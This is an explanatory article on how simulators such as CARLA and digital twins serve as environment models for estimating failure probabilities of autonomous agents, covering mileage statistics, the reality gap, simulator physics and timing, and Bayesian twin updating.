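# Digital Twins and Realistic Simulators as Environment Models for Testing Autonomous Agents

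## What an environment model is and why agents are tested in one

An autonomous agent is a system that acts in its surroundings without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, and programs that operate a computer on its owner's behalf. Before people rely on an agent, its developers want to know how often it will fail, and they usually find out partly by testing it in a model of its surroundings. An environment model is anything that gives or samples the next state of the surroundings from the current state and the agent's action. It can be a driving simulator, a neural network trained on recordings of traffic, or, for a simple enough environment, a table of probabilities. The model determines how likely each consequence of an action is, so the result of a test depends on those likelihoods as much as on the agent.

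### States, actions and transition probabilities

The usual mathematical description of an agent in its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, each giving the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a given $s$ and $a$, these probabilities add up to 1. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024), a paper on testing agents, also includes a probability distribution over starting states in the definition. Work on training agents adds a reward for each step, which a safety test does not need.

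"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The modeller can meet this condition by choosing what to include in the state. A traffic state that recorded only positions would break it, since two identical snapshots could have different futures depending on who was moving. Including speeds as well would satisfy the condition.

In one of the environments Pranger and colleagues used to test agents, an agent walks across a grid towards a goal and must avoid a patch of lava surrounded by slippery tiles. When the agent tries to move forward on a slippery tile, it reaches the tile in front with probability 3/9. Otherwise it slides onto one of several neighbouring tiles, each with probability 1/9 or 2/9. These are the environment's transition probabilities. If the real floor were more slippery than this, the same agent would fall into the lava more often.

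The agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is often a neural network. In the simplest case, the policy takes in the whole state. A real agent gets only an observation, which is whatever its sensors deliver. For example, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) points out that simulated observations are often too perfect, to the point where the agent receives the true state. A policy that passes a test under those conditions has had an easier task than it would face on the road.

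Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and a test has a well-defined quantity to measure: the probability that a failure, such as a collision, happens within a fixed number of steps. Write $f_n(s)$ for the probability of failure within $n$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is already a failure. For every other state $f_0(s)$ is 0, and for longer horizons

$$f_n(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\, f_{n-1}(s').$$

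The risk of failure over $n$ steps is the average of the risks over the remaining $n-1$ steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely that state is. Adding steps can raise this risk but never lower it, so a failure probability means little unless the number of steps is stated.

### The required mileage

We can measure the probability of common failures in the real world by letting the agent act and counting how often it fails. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated what it would take to measure the probability of road traffic deaths this way.

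Suppose a car has a fatal failure in any given mile with probability $F$. The chance that it completes $n$ miles without one is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is no higher than $F$, the tester needs so many clean miles that a car with rate $F$ would have managed them with a probability of only $1-C$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}.$$

For small $F$ the denominator is about $-F$, and at 95% confidence the numerator is about $-3$, so the required distance is about $3/F$. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a car matches that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives multipliers of $1/F$ from 2.99 to 9.21, depending on the confidence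 required. Showing that the car is ten times safer than a human driver takes ten times the distance.

The 275 million miles are a lower bound, because they leave no room for a death during the test. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Harder questions cost far more. To know the death rate to within 20%, a tester must observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock set out the miles for three questions and three kinds of harm, all at 95% confidence:

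| What the test must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failure during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

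Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost covered the smallest distance in the deaths column. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The benchmark has since changed. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles, a distance Waymo has, on paper, already passed.

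It has not, because the miles include a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news story, describes a Phoenix-area crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. The national rate counts deaths regardless of blame, so this one counts too, and with one death the formula requires about 354 million miles even at the 2022 rate. The comparison is also inexact, because Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas, while the national rate covers every kind of road. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), the company does not yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately in its statistics.

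The evidence is much clearer for less rare harms, as expected from the table. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for its human benchmark. That is the company's own comparison, but Clubic also reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million driverless miles. Real driving can evidently measure injuries, but Waymo gathered these miles while already carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could demonstrate before release.

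Another problem, which more cars would not solve, is that the formula assumes the same $F$ for all $n$ miles, while developers keep changing the software. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the architecture of driverless cars, says that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. That seems too strong for a small repair to a part that rarely matters, but someone still has to show that the repair fits that description, and they cannot do so from the mileage alone.

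A different statistical method can reduce the required distance somewhat. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reworks the calculation in Bayesian form, so that evidence from before the road test counts towards the conclusion. In its example, 69 million miles without a death support the same conclusion as 275 million in the original calculation. The size of the reduction depends on how good the earlier evidence is, however, and once deaths occur, the distances required in its examples are again too long to be practical.

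Road tests also expose other people to the failures that the tester hopes to find. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for simulation in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. They add that a simulator can repeat a rare and dangerous situation exactly, at low cost, and in many copies at once. Kalra and Paddock list virtual testing among the methods that should supplement road tests, though they expected uncertainty about safety to remain.

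### Sampling runs and computing over a table

A simulator is a program that computes successive states of a modelled environment, which need not correspond to any real place. A digital twin is a model of one particular real system, such as a specific vehicle or road junction, that is updated with data from that system. Either can be used for a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what happens next. In a replayed recording of traffic, the other cars repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the agent does.

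The most common way to estimate a failure probability with a model is to sample runs. The tester places the agent in a starting state, lets the policy choose an action, has the model draw a next state, and repeats this until a failure occurs or the run reaches its step limit. The share of runs that end in failure is the estimate. The model only has to produce a next state on demand, so the method works with very complicated simulators. The estimate has a sampling error because the number of runs is finite, and the error shrinks as that number grows. The mileage arithmetic also applies to runs. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails, a tester needs about three million runs without failure, which may be feasible on a cluster of computers.

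If the transition probabilities are available as an explicit table, the tester can instead apply the equation for $f_n(s)$ directly. The result has no sampling error and covers every state in the table, including those that random runs would seldom visit. Pranger and colleagues used such a table to test a trained policy on a slippery grid with 196 states, counting the direction the agent faces. They needed to query the policy only 33 times to establish that it met the safety requirement from 145 states and violated it from the other 51. Random runs of ten steps each found only a few of the unsafe states.

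The drawback of exact calculation is that the number of states can become very large. Ten road users who can each be in a thousand places give $10^{30}$ combinations of positions, without counting their speeds. The largest example in the paper is a skiing video game with about 2.2 million states, and a full evaluation of it took around two hours. Pranger and colleagues also specify that their guarantees are valid under the given model. An exact calculation removes sampling error but does not correct errors in the model's transition probabilities.

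### False confidence and false alarms

Da and colleagues write the problem as $P_s(s'|s,a) \neq P_r(s'|s,a)$, meaning that the same action in the same state leads to different next states in the simulator than in reality, or to the same next states with different probabilities. This is one source of the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. The gap also includes differences in what the agent observes and in how its commands take effect.

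Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways the gap between a simulator and reality can make test results misleading. If the simulator is more benign than reality, the test can produce false confidence because the agent passes without revealing failures that will occur in the real world. A simulator can also produce false alarms, which are failures that do not occur in reality. For example, a simulated car might skid on a bend because the program models the tyres incorrectly, and engineers might then spend weeks correcting a sound driving policy.

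False alarms are expensive, but an engineer can investigate one by trying to reproduce the failed run on a test track. False confidence leaves no failed run to investigate, so the first sign of trouble may be an accident.

The same simulator can overstate some risks and understate others. Its pedestrians might step into the road too often while its brakes work too well, and these errors might cancel in the overall failure probability. Da and colleagues define the gap for a policy as its measured performance in simulation minus its performance in reality. In this case the gap would be zero, although the model was wrong in two places. It would not stay zero for a different policy, such as one that drove more slowly past pavements and so relied less on its brakes.

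Running the simulator more often does not reduce the model error, which is the difference between the simulator's probabilities and the real ones. A million extra runs will only give the simulator's own failure probability to several decimal places.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

A small example makes it possible to follow such errors with pencil and paper. A car approaches a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb. The scene lasts ten seconds, and each second is one step. In every second the pedestrian steps out with probability $p$. When that happens, the car fails to stop with probability $q$, and there is a collision, which ends the scene. If the car does stop, the pedestrian returns to the kerb and the next second begins like the one before. (Real pedestrians are less patient, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic short.)

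The policy is the same throughout. The car keeps driving until it detects someone in the road, then brakes. The value of $p$ depends on how people behave, and in a driving simulator it comes from the traffic model, which determines how other road users move. The value of $q$ depends on everything that happens between the pedestrian stepping out and the car stopping, including whether the sensors detect the person, how soon the policy brakes, and how well the tyres grip.

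| | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, pedestrian steps out in a given second | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $q$, car then fails to stop | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The failure probability is the probability of a collision at some point in the ten seconds. A tester would know only the numbers in the simulator's column. Both are too low, so this simulator would make the tester too confident in the agent.

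## How a driving simulator such as CARLA computes the next state

The table for the kerb example listed $p$ and $q$ as two numbers, but a driving simulator has no setting for $q$. Whether the simulated car stops in time depends on thousands of calculations about tyres, brakes, camera images and other people's movements, and these calculations determine the failure probability. To judge that probability, a tester has to know what the calculations include and leave out.

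CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced it in a paper also called *CARLA*. They built it on Unreal Engine 4, a game engine, which is software that provides graphics and physics for video games. According to CARLA's documentation, the current release is 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. This release has built-in support for Autoware, an open-source driving program, so testers can connect a complete driving system as well as a research policy. The Japanese company TIER IV (2026) announced in November 2026 that it had contributed to this support.

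Many tests still use older versions. The experiments in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, ran in CARLA 0.9.15, which uses Unreal Engine 4 and a different physics engine from the versions built on Unreal Engine 5. Readers therefore need the version number to know which environment model a test used.

### One step of the simulation

CARLA consists of a server, which computes the simulated world, and a client, which contains the agent under test. A step begins when the client sends the server three numbers, for steering, throttle and brake. The server's physics engine then computes how the agent's car moves. CARLA's Traffic Manager sends commands to the other cars on autopilot, and a separate controller moves the pedestrians. The sensor models compute what the agent's cameras, lidar and radar would detect in the new state, and the clock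 moves forward. The client receives the readings, and the policy uses them to choose the next three numbers.

### Tyres, suspension and wet roads

The vehicle model turns the throttle value into engine torque, and the torque into a force between the tyres and the road. The suspension affects how the car's weight is spread over the wheels, which matters because a tyre grips better under a heavier load. Once the physics engine has the total force $F$ on a car of mass $m$, it updates the speed $v$ and position $x$ over a short time $h$. In the simplest scheme of this kind,

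$$v_{\text{new}} = v + h\,\frac{F}{m}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v_{\text{new}}.$$

These formulas treat the force as constant during $h$, so they are accurate only if $h$ is small. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, a documentation page for the Unreal Engine 4 versions, gives a default of 0.01 seconds and describes a test of longer physics steps. In that test, a car's speed began to deviate once $h$ exceeded 0.01 seconds and deviated further as $h$ grew. A tester who lengthens the physics step to save computing time therefore also changes how the simulated car moves.

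The 2017 version used Unreal's standard vehicle model, which ran on the PhysX physics engine, and CARLA's developers adjusted the parameters until the cars moved realistically. *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021) lists wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass among the features that later versions model more realistically. CARLA's *release 0.10.0* (2024) switched the vehicles to Chaos, the physics engine of Unreal Engine 5, and added potholes and speed bumps to one of the towns, which shake the car and its sensors. The project itself describes the new suspension as more realistic, but a generic saloon car with good suspension can still brake differently from the particular car a company wants to test.

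How much detail a vehicle model needs depends on the manoeuvre. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, trained steering policies for a small electric car on two models of it, using simulation software from Siemens instead of CARLA. The simpler one, the single-track model, merges the two wheels on each axle into one and assumes that the tyres never slip. Its heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

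$$\dot\theta = \frac{v \tan\delta \cos\beta}{L},$$

where $\delta$ is the steering angle, $L$ the distance between the axles, and $\beta$ the angle between the direction in which the car points and the one in which it travels. At a given steering angle, a car going twice as fast turns twice as fast. Nothing in the equation prevents it from taking a tight bend at 150 km/h, where real tyres would slide.

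The other model had 15 degrees of freedom, or independent ways in which the car and its parts could move. It took 11.7 hours for 100,000 steps, compared with 42 minutes for the single-track model. Voogd and colleagues first compared the policies in simulation, on the detailed model. The policy trained on the single-track model strayed 17.5 cm from its path on average, compared with 26.3 cm for the better of the two policies trained on the detailed model. They then tested the policies in the real car in a closed car park and were surprised that the single-track policy did considerably worse than it had in simulation. Real tyre slip may not fully explain this, because training on the detailed model also included random changes to the car's physical parameters, which tends to make a policy more robust.

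A simulator can show rain without computing how it affects braking. A car that brakes fully from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. From 50 km/h that is about 12 metres on a dry road with $\mu = 0.8$, and about 20 metres on a wet one with $\mu = 0.5$. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe weather settings for sunlight, sky, fog, cloud, precipitation and puddles, all of which change the rendered image, but mention no effect on the tyres. If the friction keeps its dry value, the simulated car still stops in 12 metres in rain, and $q$ comes out too low when it should be high. A tester who wants wet roads has to check whether the rain setting lowers the friction in their version, and lower it separately if it doesn't.

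### Cars and pedestrians around the agent

In the 2017 version of CARLA, a basic controller kept the other cars in their lanes, made them obey traffic lights and speed limits, and chose their direction at junctions. The Traffic Manager now does this. Rules like these produce orderly traffic, so drivers misjudge gaps or run red lights only if the tester arranges it. Since release 0.9.9, CARLA (2020) has also let testers switch off the full vehicle physics for cars far from the agent, which saves computing time. This is probably harmless in most tests, although a distant car might then take a bend faster than its tyres would allow.

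Pedestrians in the 2017 version follow a map that weights each location to favour pavements and marked crossings, so they mostly keep to these but can cross the road anywhere. They also try to avoid vehicles. Some carry smartphones for visual variety, but this doesn't make them less attentive. When a car hits a pedestrian, the program deletes that pedestrian and creates a new one somewhere else. This is enough for counting collisions, but it means the simulator can't reproduce second impacts like the one that killed the motorcyclist in Phoenix.

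In the kerb example, $p$ would result from this cost map, the avoidance rule and the number of pedestrians, not from measurements on a street. Real people also respond to the approaching car in ways that an avoidance rule does not capture. For example, someone at the kerb may step out because they see the car slowing down. An agent that brakes early would then face a higher $p$ than one that brakes late, and a simulator with the same rule for everyone would miss this difference when a tester compares the two agents. Traffic models learned from recorded driving are one attempt to capture such reactions.

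### Cameras, lidar and radar

The game engine produces a camera image by rendering the scene from the camera's position, much as it would for a player. The first version of CARLA offered only cameras and two "pseudo-sensors", which gave the exact distance to every point in the image and the exact category of every object. The pseudo-sensors let a tester give the agent perfect perception and see whether its failures disappear. If they do, the problem was in either the agent's perception or the rendered images.

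Current versions also simulate radar and lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The simplest lidar model follows each pulse in a straight line to the first solid surface and returns the distance. In real rain, drops scatter some of the light, so some pulses never come back and others return from a drop in front of the car. An agent tested with the simple model would still receive a complete set of measurements in a simulated storm.

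Developers often add random noise to sensor readings, and CARLA's change log records a seed for this noise in release 0.9.11. This noise does not necessarily imitate the effects of rain. If each reading has an independent error, the agent can average the errors away over a few frames, but averaging doesn't help when spray from a lorry hides the same pedestrian in every frame for two seconds. Two sensor models with the same error rate per reading can therefore give very different values of $q$.

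The post *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (2025), by MattRoweEAIF, describes the addition of Cosmos Transfer1, an Nvidia model that changes the architecture, vehicles, weather or lighting in CARLA's output according to a written prompt. This exposes the agent's perception to many more kinds of images. The simulated physics stays the same, so a street restyled to look snowy has the same grip as before.

### The clock, and delays that vanish

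CARLA can advance its clock in fixed steps, such as 0.05 seconds, or in variable steps, each as long as the computer needed for the last calculation. An older edition of CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* lists the variable step as the default. With variable steps, the physics depends slightly on the computer's speed, and rounding errors in the recorded times accumulate until a run can't be repeated exactly. Fixed steps have an upper limit. In that edition, the physics engine divided each step into at most six parts of 1/60 of a second, so a step longer than 0.1 seconds left time that the physics didn't cover.

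The tester must also decide whether the simulator waits for the agent. According to *Configuring the simulation*, an early page of CARLA's documentation, the simulator in synchronous mode stops at each frame until the client's command arrives. This prevents a slow client from missing sensor data, but it also means that no simulated time passes while the agent chooses an action. If a neural network takes 0.2 seconds to choose, a real car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time, while the simulated car does not move.

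In asynchronous mode, the simulated world keeps moving while the agent computes, but the delay depends on the tester's workstation, whose processor may be faster or slower than the car's. A better solution is to stay in synchronous mode and delay each command by a fixed number of steps that matches the delay measured in the vehicle.

Brakes and steering motors also take time to respond, and Voogd and colleagues list such actuation delays among the causes of the reality gap. A simulator that applies a command at full strength in the next step omits this delay. In the kerb example, every delay the simulator omits makes $q$ too low.

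### Where the probabilities come from

A computer program does not produce chance events by itself. It uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting number, the seed. One step of the simulator can be written as

$$s' = g(s, a, \xi),$$

where $g$ stands for all the calculations described above and $\xi$ for the random numbers used in the step. The transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$ is then the probability of drawing a $\xi$ for which $g(s,a,\xi) = s'$. With a fixed seed and a fixed time step, the program is meant to produce the same run every time. Chance enters when the tester changes the seed, draws features of the scenario at random, or adjusts settings such as the density of traffic. The failure probability that comes out is the share of those draws that lead to a failure.

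The tester therefore chooses the probabilities, unless someone has fitted them to data. Voogd and colleagues drew the car's mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness from normal distributions, to allow for changes in factors such as road conditions and the number of passengers. A normal distribution only approximates the effect of passengers, who come in whole numbers, but a rough spread of values is good enough for training a robust policy. To estimate how often the car will fail, the tester would need the distribution of loads that real cars carry.

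Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose their weather in a similar way. They tested three driving agents with 25 drives for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. One of the two weather sets consisted of cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset, which none of the agents had encountered in training. This was a reasonable test of whether the agents could cope with unfamiliar light. However, the success rate in that set describes driving in an imaginary place with only those two conditions, and a different mix would give a different rate for the same agent.

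Testers can also write such distributions for CARLA in Scenic, a language for describing random scenarios. A Scenic program might place a pedestrian anywhere between 10 and 40 metres ahead of the car, with every distance equally likely. This uniform distribution is an assumption about the world, although it looks like a neutral default.

How often the program draws a value also matters. Suppose a survey finds that pedestrians at a certain kerb step out with an average probability of 0.01 per second. If every pedestrian has this probability, the chance that a given pedestrian steps out at least once in ten seconds is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. The average would be the same if one pedestrian in ten were impatient, with a probability of 0.1 per second, and the others never stepped out. The chance for a randomly chosen pedestrian would then be $0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{10})$, or 6.5%, and only the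 impatient minority would step out, often repeatedly. To simulate the second case correctly, the program must draw each pedestrian's character once and keep it for the whole run. In a Markov decision process, that character becomes part of the state, even though the agent cannot observe it.

### Randomness that nobody put in

In practice, game engines do not always produce the same result when a run is repeated. Chance et al., in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much the paths of vehicles and other road users in CARLA varied between repeated runs. They considered a deviation of up to 1 cm acceptable for testing in a city, but under some conditions they found deviations of up to 59 cm from the average path. CARLA stayed within the 1 cm limit only when the computer's load was at or below 75% and the run ended as soon as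 a vehicle collided with something.

Half a metre can separate a near miss from a collision, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next because another program was running. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this flakiness, software engineers' term for tests whose results change even though the code has not.

One cause is the race condition, in which a program performs several calculations at once and the result depends on which finishes first. For example, if two simulated cars reach a junction together, the one whose calculation finishes first might claim the right of way. Release 0.9.11 removed this cause from the traffic model by adding a deterministic mode to the Traffic Manager (CARLA, 2020). This mode processes the vehicles in a fixed order and uses a seed set by the tester, but it works only if both the simulated world and the Traffic Manager run synchronously.

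Another cause is a link between physics and graphics. If the length of a physics step depends on how quickly the computer draws each frame, a busy graphics card changes how the cars move. BeamNG, another driving simulator, has an option to remove this link. According to BeamNG's *Deterministic Mode*, the option does not yet make every scenario deterministic, because other sources of randomness remain.

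This scatter is a poor substitute for the unpredictability of real traffic, because its size depends on the computer. Chance et al. reduced it to within a centimetre by lowering the computer's load, which has no effect on how much real cars wander in their lanes. There is also no reason to expect the scatter where real uncertainty is greatest, such as in a pedestrian's decision to cross. If a test needs cars whose positions vary by half a metre, the tester can draw those positions from a distribution measured on real roads, which gives the same variation on every computer.

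Unintended scatter also makes the reality gap harder to measure. When a simulated car ends up 40 cm from where the real one did, and repeated simulations differ by up to 59 cm, a single comparison cannot show whether the vehicle model is wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise treat flakiness as a complication in measuring the gap, not as part of it.

The figures of Chance et al. apply to the software and settings they tested. Because they found that the load on the computer affects the variation between runs, they developed a general procedure for testers to measure it in their own set-up. A simple version is to run one seeded scenario many times under the load planned for the real tests and compare the paths. CARLA's recorder cannot replace this check because it plays back stored positions without recomputing them. The playback is exact, though, which makes it useful for looking at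 a failure again.

### What the tester gains

Despite these simplifications, one advantage of a simulator over a road test is access to the state. CARLA supplies the exact position and outline of every moving object, along with the agent's speed, acceleration and collisions, so a program can detect a failure and measure how close the car came to one. However, the positions are not the complete state in the Markov sense, because what happens next also depends on where each pedestrian is heading and how far the random number generator has advanced through its sequence.

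Another advantage is that a simulator can do many runs. The previous section's three million runs, at ten seconds each, add up to 347 days of simulated time. If each copy of the simulator runs in real time, a hundred copies finish in about three and a half days. Rendering the sensor data takes much of the computing power, and since release 0.9.14, CARLA (2022) has been able to spread this work across several graphics cards.

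A simulator can run much faster if it doesn't render images. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues describe a program for training driving agents on CARLA's maps that computes how road users move without rendering camera images. They report 10.5 million steps per second on eight graphics cards, counting each simulated driver's steps separately. At that rate, three million runs of a hundred steps each, with one driver per run, would take about half a minute. Without images, however, the test covers only the agent's driving decisions and not its perception.

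The tester can also reset the world and start from any situation. In the kerb example, with $p = 0.01$, the pedestrian never steps out in nine out of ten runs, so these runs provide no information about the brakes. If the tester starts every run at the moment when the pedestrian enters the road, each run helps to estimate $q$. The tester then has to get $p$ from another source, preferably observations of real pedestrians at a real kerb.

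## How a digital twin is fitted to a real system and kept up to date

In the kerb example, $q$ is specific to one car and $p$ to one kerb, so both have to come from measurements. Both also change over time, for instance when the tyres wear or a school opens across the road. A digital twin regularly takes in new measurements to keep up with such changes.

### Grieves, NASA and the National Academies

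According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), Michael Grieves introduced the digital twin in the early 2000s while working on product lifecycle management, the practice of tracking a product from design to disposal. In an influential definition, NASA later described a twin as a probabilistic simulation of a vehicle as built, which uses physical models, sensor data and the fleet's history to mirror the life of the real vehicle. "As built" is important because two aircraft made from the same drawings are never quite identical.

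The definition in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) also covers natural and social systems. It requires a virtual counterpart that mimics the real system's structure, context and behaviour, takes in data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions. Two-way interaction is central to the definition, with data flowing from the real system to the virtual one and decisions flowing back.

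Chen and colleagues distinguish digital twins from simpler models by which data flows are automatic. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the real system to the virtual one, and in a digital twin they flow automatically both ways. Few projects meet this standard. They cite a review in which fewer than 10% of studies on digital twins demonstrated any feedback to the physical system.

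For testing, a twin doesn't need to send commands back to the real system. A model that tracks the wear of a car's brakes is equally useful either way, so a digital shadow, which only receives data, is enough. The data from the real system is necessary, because without it the twin is an ordinary simulator, however well its vehicle model was chosen.

Many "twins" in driving research are static replicas. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (Samak, Samak et al., 2025) describes a digital twin of the Polaris RZR, an off-road vehicle, in a virtual forest. The twin models the engine, suspension, tyres and brakes, with the braking distance calibrated at 60 mph. Samak and colleagues ran it through 128 test cases that varied the time of day, the weather and parts of the driving software. None of these variations requires new data from the vehicle. A scanned test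 track or a street scene reconstructed from recordings can also be static. A static replica may be excellent soon after calibration, but it does not update when the real system changes, for example when a vehicle's brakes wear.

### One update, step by step

*A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale* (Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox, 2020) describes in general form how a twin is updated. It uses a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain quantities and whose arrows show which of them depend directly on which others. The real system has a physical state that nobody can observe completely, and it produces data $o_t$ at time $t$. The twin has a digital state $d_t$, a list of numbers that sets the parameters of its models and is much shorter than a full description of the physical state. An action $u_t$ then affects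 both the real system and the twin's prediction for the next step.

One example is a drone with 24 strain gauges on its wing, which measure how much the surface stretches. In flight, the digital state is the damage to two regions of the wing, expressed as a 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% loss of stiffness in each region. The actions are a gentle turn, which loads the wing with twice the drone's weight (2g), and a steep 3g turn, which is quicker but more likely to cause damage.

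Each update combines two factors:

$$p(d_t \mid d_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, o_t) \;\propto\; p(d_t \mid d_{t-1}, u_{t-1})\; p(o_t \mid d_t).$$

The first factor on the right is the transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$, where $s$ is the digital state and $a$ is the turn. The second is the probability of the measurement if the wing were in state $d_t$. The sign $\propto$ means the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

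Suppose the twin starts with an undamaged wing and the drone makes a steep turn. Kapteyn and colleagues give each region of the wing a 0.10 probability of losing another 20% of its stiffness in a steep turn, and 0.05 in a gentle one. The twin therefore predicts a 90% chance that a given region is still undamaged and a 10% chance that it is damaged.

The next step is to compare the expected reading with the measured one. Suppose a gauge should show a stretch of 1,000 parts per million on an undamaged wing and 1,200 on a damaged one, and it actually shows 1,150. (These three readings are invented, but the paper assumes sensor noise with a standard deviation of 125.) If the noise is normally distributed, this reading is 1.9 times as likely on a damaged wing, which raises the probability of damage from 10% to 17%. If three more gauges have the same expected and measured values, the probability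 rises to 59%.

The increase from 17% to 59% depends on the assumption that the gauges' errors are independent. If the twin underestimates the load on the wing, all four gauges will differ from the prediction in the same direction, and counting them as four separate pieces of evidence will make the estimated probability of damage too high.

The last step is to correct the parameters. If a region got worse in 20 out of 100 steep turns, the transition probability of 0.10 would be wrong, and adjusting the damage estimate would not fix it. Kapteyn and colleagues skip this step for the damage probabilities. They assume fixed values of 0.05 and 0.10, and note that an engineer would normally estimate them from experiments, damage simulations or the records of similar drones.

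An error in these values does limited harm when the twin monitors a drone in flight, because the next measurement corrects the damage estimate. A simulated test has no real measurements, so the error goes uncorrected. If a region has a 0.10 probability of getting worse in each steep turn, the chance that it gets worse at least once in ten turns is 65%. If the true probability is 0.20, that chance is 89%. A twin that tracks a drone's present state well can therefore still be a poor environment model for testing.

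The flight in this demonstration was simulated. The twin switched to gentle turns within two steps of when the wing's true condition required it, even though Kapteyn and colleagues had deliberately made the damage develop differently from the twin's assumptions. However, they computed the "true" strains with the twin's own structural model. The result therefore shows that the update can cope with wrong transition probabilities and somewhat noisier sensors, but it doesn't show whether the update can cope with a wing that bends differently from the model.

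### Learning the probabilities from counts

*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making* (Varetti, Torzoni and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing step to the same kind of twin by treating the transition probabilities as unknown and updating them by counting. The twin begins with imaginary observations that express the engineer's initial opinion, and each real transition adds 1 to the corresponding count. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution over the probabilities. If $\alpha_i$ is the initial count for outcome $i$ and $N_i$ is the number of times it has occurred, the new count is $\alpha_i + N_i$, and the average estimate of the outcome's probability is that count divided by the total of all the counts.

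Each second, the pedestrian at the kerb either steps out or stays. A tester who trusts the simulator's $p = 0.01$ a little might start with 1 step-out in 100 imaginary seconds. If a camera then records 20 step-outs in 1,000 seconds, the estimate becomes 21/1,100, or 0.019, which is close to the real probability of 0.02. A tester who trusts the simulator more might start with 100 step-outs in 10,000 imaginary seconds. The same recording would then move the estimate only to 120/11,000, or 0.011.

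The method would be a bad way to learn $q$. With 20 step-outs and a real $q$ of 0.05, the camera should record about one collision, which is too few for a reliable estimate and could still hurt someone. A tester has to estimate $q$ from harmless measurements, such as braking distances and detection delays.

Varetti and colleagues tested their twin on a simulation of the Hörnefors railway bridge in Sweden. The twin modelled 37 states, with the bridge either undamaged or damaged at one of six levels in one of six places. At each step it could leave the bridge alone, restrict it to light trains, or order a minor or complete repair. In 100 simulated lifetimes of 60 steps each, the twin that updated its probabilities from counts earned a 17% higher reward than the one that kept its initial probabilities. The two tracked the damage almost equally accurately, at 93.6% and 93.15%, so, as with the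 drone, knowing the present state did not ensure good predictions of what would happen next.

The initial probabilities in this experiment were mostly accurate. For a damaged bridge left alone, the starting counts implied a 48% chance of staying at the same damage level, 33% of getting worse by one level and 19% by two. The simulated bridge used about 45%, 36% and 18%, apart from a small extra drift. The large error was in the effect of a minor repair. The twin started with a 41% chance of a two-level improvement, when the true figure was about 75%. Much of the gain probably came from learning that repairs worked better than expected. Varetti and colleagues warn that with a worse starting point, the twin that doesn't learn can let the bridge fail.

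Errors in the state estimates can affect a test that uses the learned probabilities, because these come from counts of transitions between estimated states. The neural networks that estimate the damage from vibrations chose the right state 91.39% of the time. If they mistake one damage level for the next, the twin may count deterioration that never happened. A transition with an initial probability of exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the later evidence, so Varetti and colleagues add a very small probability to every transition. They chose the size of this addition rather than measuring it.

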